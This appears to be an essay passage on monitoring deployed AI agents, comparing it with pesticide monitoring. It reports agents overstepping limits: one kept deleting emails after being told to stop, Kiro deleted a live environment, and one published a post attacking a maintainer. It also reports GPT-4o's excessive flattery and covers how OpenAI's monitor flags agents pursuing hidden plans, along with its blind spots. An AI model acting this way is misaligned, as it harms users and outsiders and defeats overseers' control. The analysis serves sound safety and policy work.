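A trial on a small practice inbox misled Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. According to her account in February 2026, OpenClaw, the agent software later used in the App Store trial, had handled the practice inbox without trouble. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. It started deleting emails and kept going when she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to halt it. She said the real inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction.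 A practice inbox of realistic size might have exposed the problem.

The *Financial Times* reported the same month that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, which took a tool that customers used to track their costs offline for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the agent. Testing Kiro alone in a sandbox could show whether it tends to choose such drastic repairs, but would miss the employee's excessive access.

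The last accident harmed someone who had never chosen to use the agent. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change submitted by an agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Its owner was anonymous, so it was hard for outsiders to tell how much of this the agent had done unprompted. A sandbox could have shown the behaviour only if it had included a person who rejected the agent's work and somewhere to publish a response.

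Like the four wildlife cases, these accidents came to light because they caused harm, so they don't show how often agents do such things or whether agents do them more often than people. They are still useful for designing tests. Weidinger and colleagues recommend feeding monitoring results back into earlier evaluations, and each of these accidents suggests something to add to a sandbox, such as a larger inbox.

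### A rate from OpenAI's own coding agents

OpenAI has published figures from its automatic monitoring of the coding agents its employees use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised moderate-severity alerts about roughly 1,000 conversations. In many of these, staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which is meant for serious problems such as an agent pursuing a hidden plan.

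If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and each conversation counts as one run, the monitor raised a moderate alert in no more than about one run in 20,000. By the 3/*n* rule, zero alerts at the highest level in 20 million runs would put the upper limit on their rate at about one in 7 million. Both figures assume that the monitor misses nothing.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and it found others that they might have overlooked. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 cases, for example, the monitor could still be missing up to 14% of similar ones. Employees and the monitor might also miss the same kinds of harm, such as a plausible change to a file that nobody opens for months.

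The alert rate also doesn't measure how often side effects occur, because the monitor looks for signs that an agent is working against its user's intentions. An agent that destroys a file by mistake might not trigger an alert. The agents' users were OpenAI employees, who probably know more than most customers about how agents go wrong.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. However, *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products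 such as machinery. Many office and coding agents will probably not count as high-risk.

Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also promise to monitor their models after release and to meet deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

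California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

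The four accidents would probably fall outside SB 53, because nobody died or suffered physical injury and none of them pointed to a catastrophe. It is less clear whether a lost database counts as serious damage to property under the EU rules. In any case, Replit built its agent on other companies' models, so a duty on model developers would apply only if those developers heard about the accident. None of these laws requires a company to publish how often its agents make unauthorised changes.

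### What monitors can see in each field

Monitoring pesticides and monitoring agents present nearly opposite problems. Anyone can sample a stream, but it is difficult to find out what farmers sprayed upstream. An agent's developer may have a record of every command the agent ran, but the record usually doesn't extend beyond the systems the agent can reach. Logs could show that an agent published a blog post about Shambaugh but not how the post affected him.

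Few people can read those logs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares what different groups can examine and concludes that no single group has a complete view. A company's staff can inspect everything inside the system, while independent researchers can usually only send inputs and study the outputs. Users may be the first to notice harm in everyday work.

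Privacy restricts access even within a company. OpenAI left business customers out of its study of ChatGPT conversations, although agents that work for businesses are especially likely to handle other people's records. As a partial solution, a company could borrow from the standard bumblebee colonies by placing identical decoy files in many live systems and recording any changes to them. No legitimate task would involve these files, so the company could count one kind of overstep without reading its customers' documents.

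Developers can also withdraw an agent much faster than regulators can remove a pesticide or veterinary drug. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. In India, ten years passed between the count that revealed the vultures' decline and the ban on diclofenac for veterinary use. But a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded their own copies, and withdrawing an agent doesn't undo the emails it has sent. Secrets it has leaked also remain exposed, much as a long-lasting pesticide stays in the soil after farmers stop using it.

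### Whether the public has to bear the test

Monitoring finds harm only after someone has suffered it, which is an objection to relying on it. Neither the walkers harmed by metam-sodium in western France nor Shambaugh, who was harmed by an agent, had agreed to take part in a test. A company might also have less reason to test thoroughly before release if it expects users to find the faults.

One option is to release a product in stages and decide beforehand what result will stop the release. Regulators have considered a similar approach for pesticides. *Framework for field trials for side-effects of pesticides* (de Jong, 1995) proposed that when a field trial gives no clear answer, authorities could approve the pesticide on condition that monitoring continues.

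Suppose a developer will accept one harmful deletion per 10,000 tasks. It first releases an agent for 10,000 tasks and stops if there are four or more harmful deletions. If there are fewer, it allows another 100,000 tasks and stops if there are 17 or more. The table shows the chance that each stage would stop the release, assuming that the deletions are independent and the developer detects them all.

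| True rate of harmful deletions | First stage (10,000 tasks) | Second stage (100,000 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 (acceptable) | 2% | 3% |
| 2 per 10,000 | 14% | 78% |
| 10 per 10,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

An agent with ten times the acceptable rate of harmful deletions would typically make its fourth after about 4,000 tasks. If the developer had released the same agent for ten million tasks at once without monitoring, it would have made about 10,000. The first stage would probably not catch an agent with twice the acceptable rate, but the second probably would.

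Staged release catches a side effect only if the developer measures something that would reveal it. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group of users before the full release, and those users seemed to like it. The test measured whether users liked the model, which was a poor way to detect excessive flattery.

Each stage must also last long enough for delayed harm, such as a faulty backup, to appear. Some harm may depend on how many people use a product at once, as Milner and Boyd argue, and a small first stage would not show it. For example, a few agents that send unwanted code changes are a nuisance to volunteers like Shambaugh, but thousands might overwhelm them.

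Early users can accept the risk knowingly, but outsiders usually can't. During the first stages, developers could therefore require a person to approve any message to an outsider and any permanent deletion. They could also record what the agent would have done without that check, then relax the requirement for one kind of action at a time, as long as few mistakes were being blocked.
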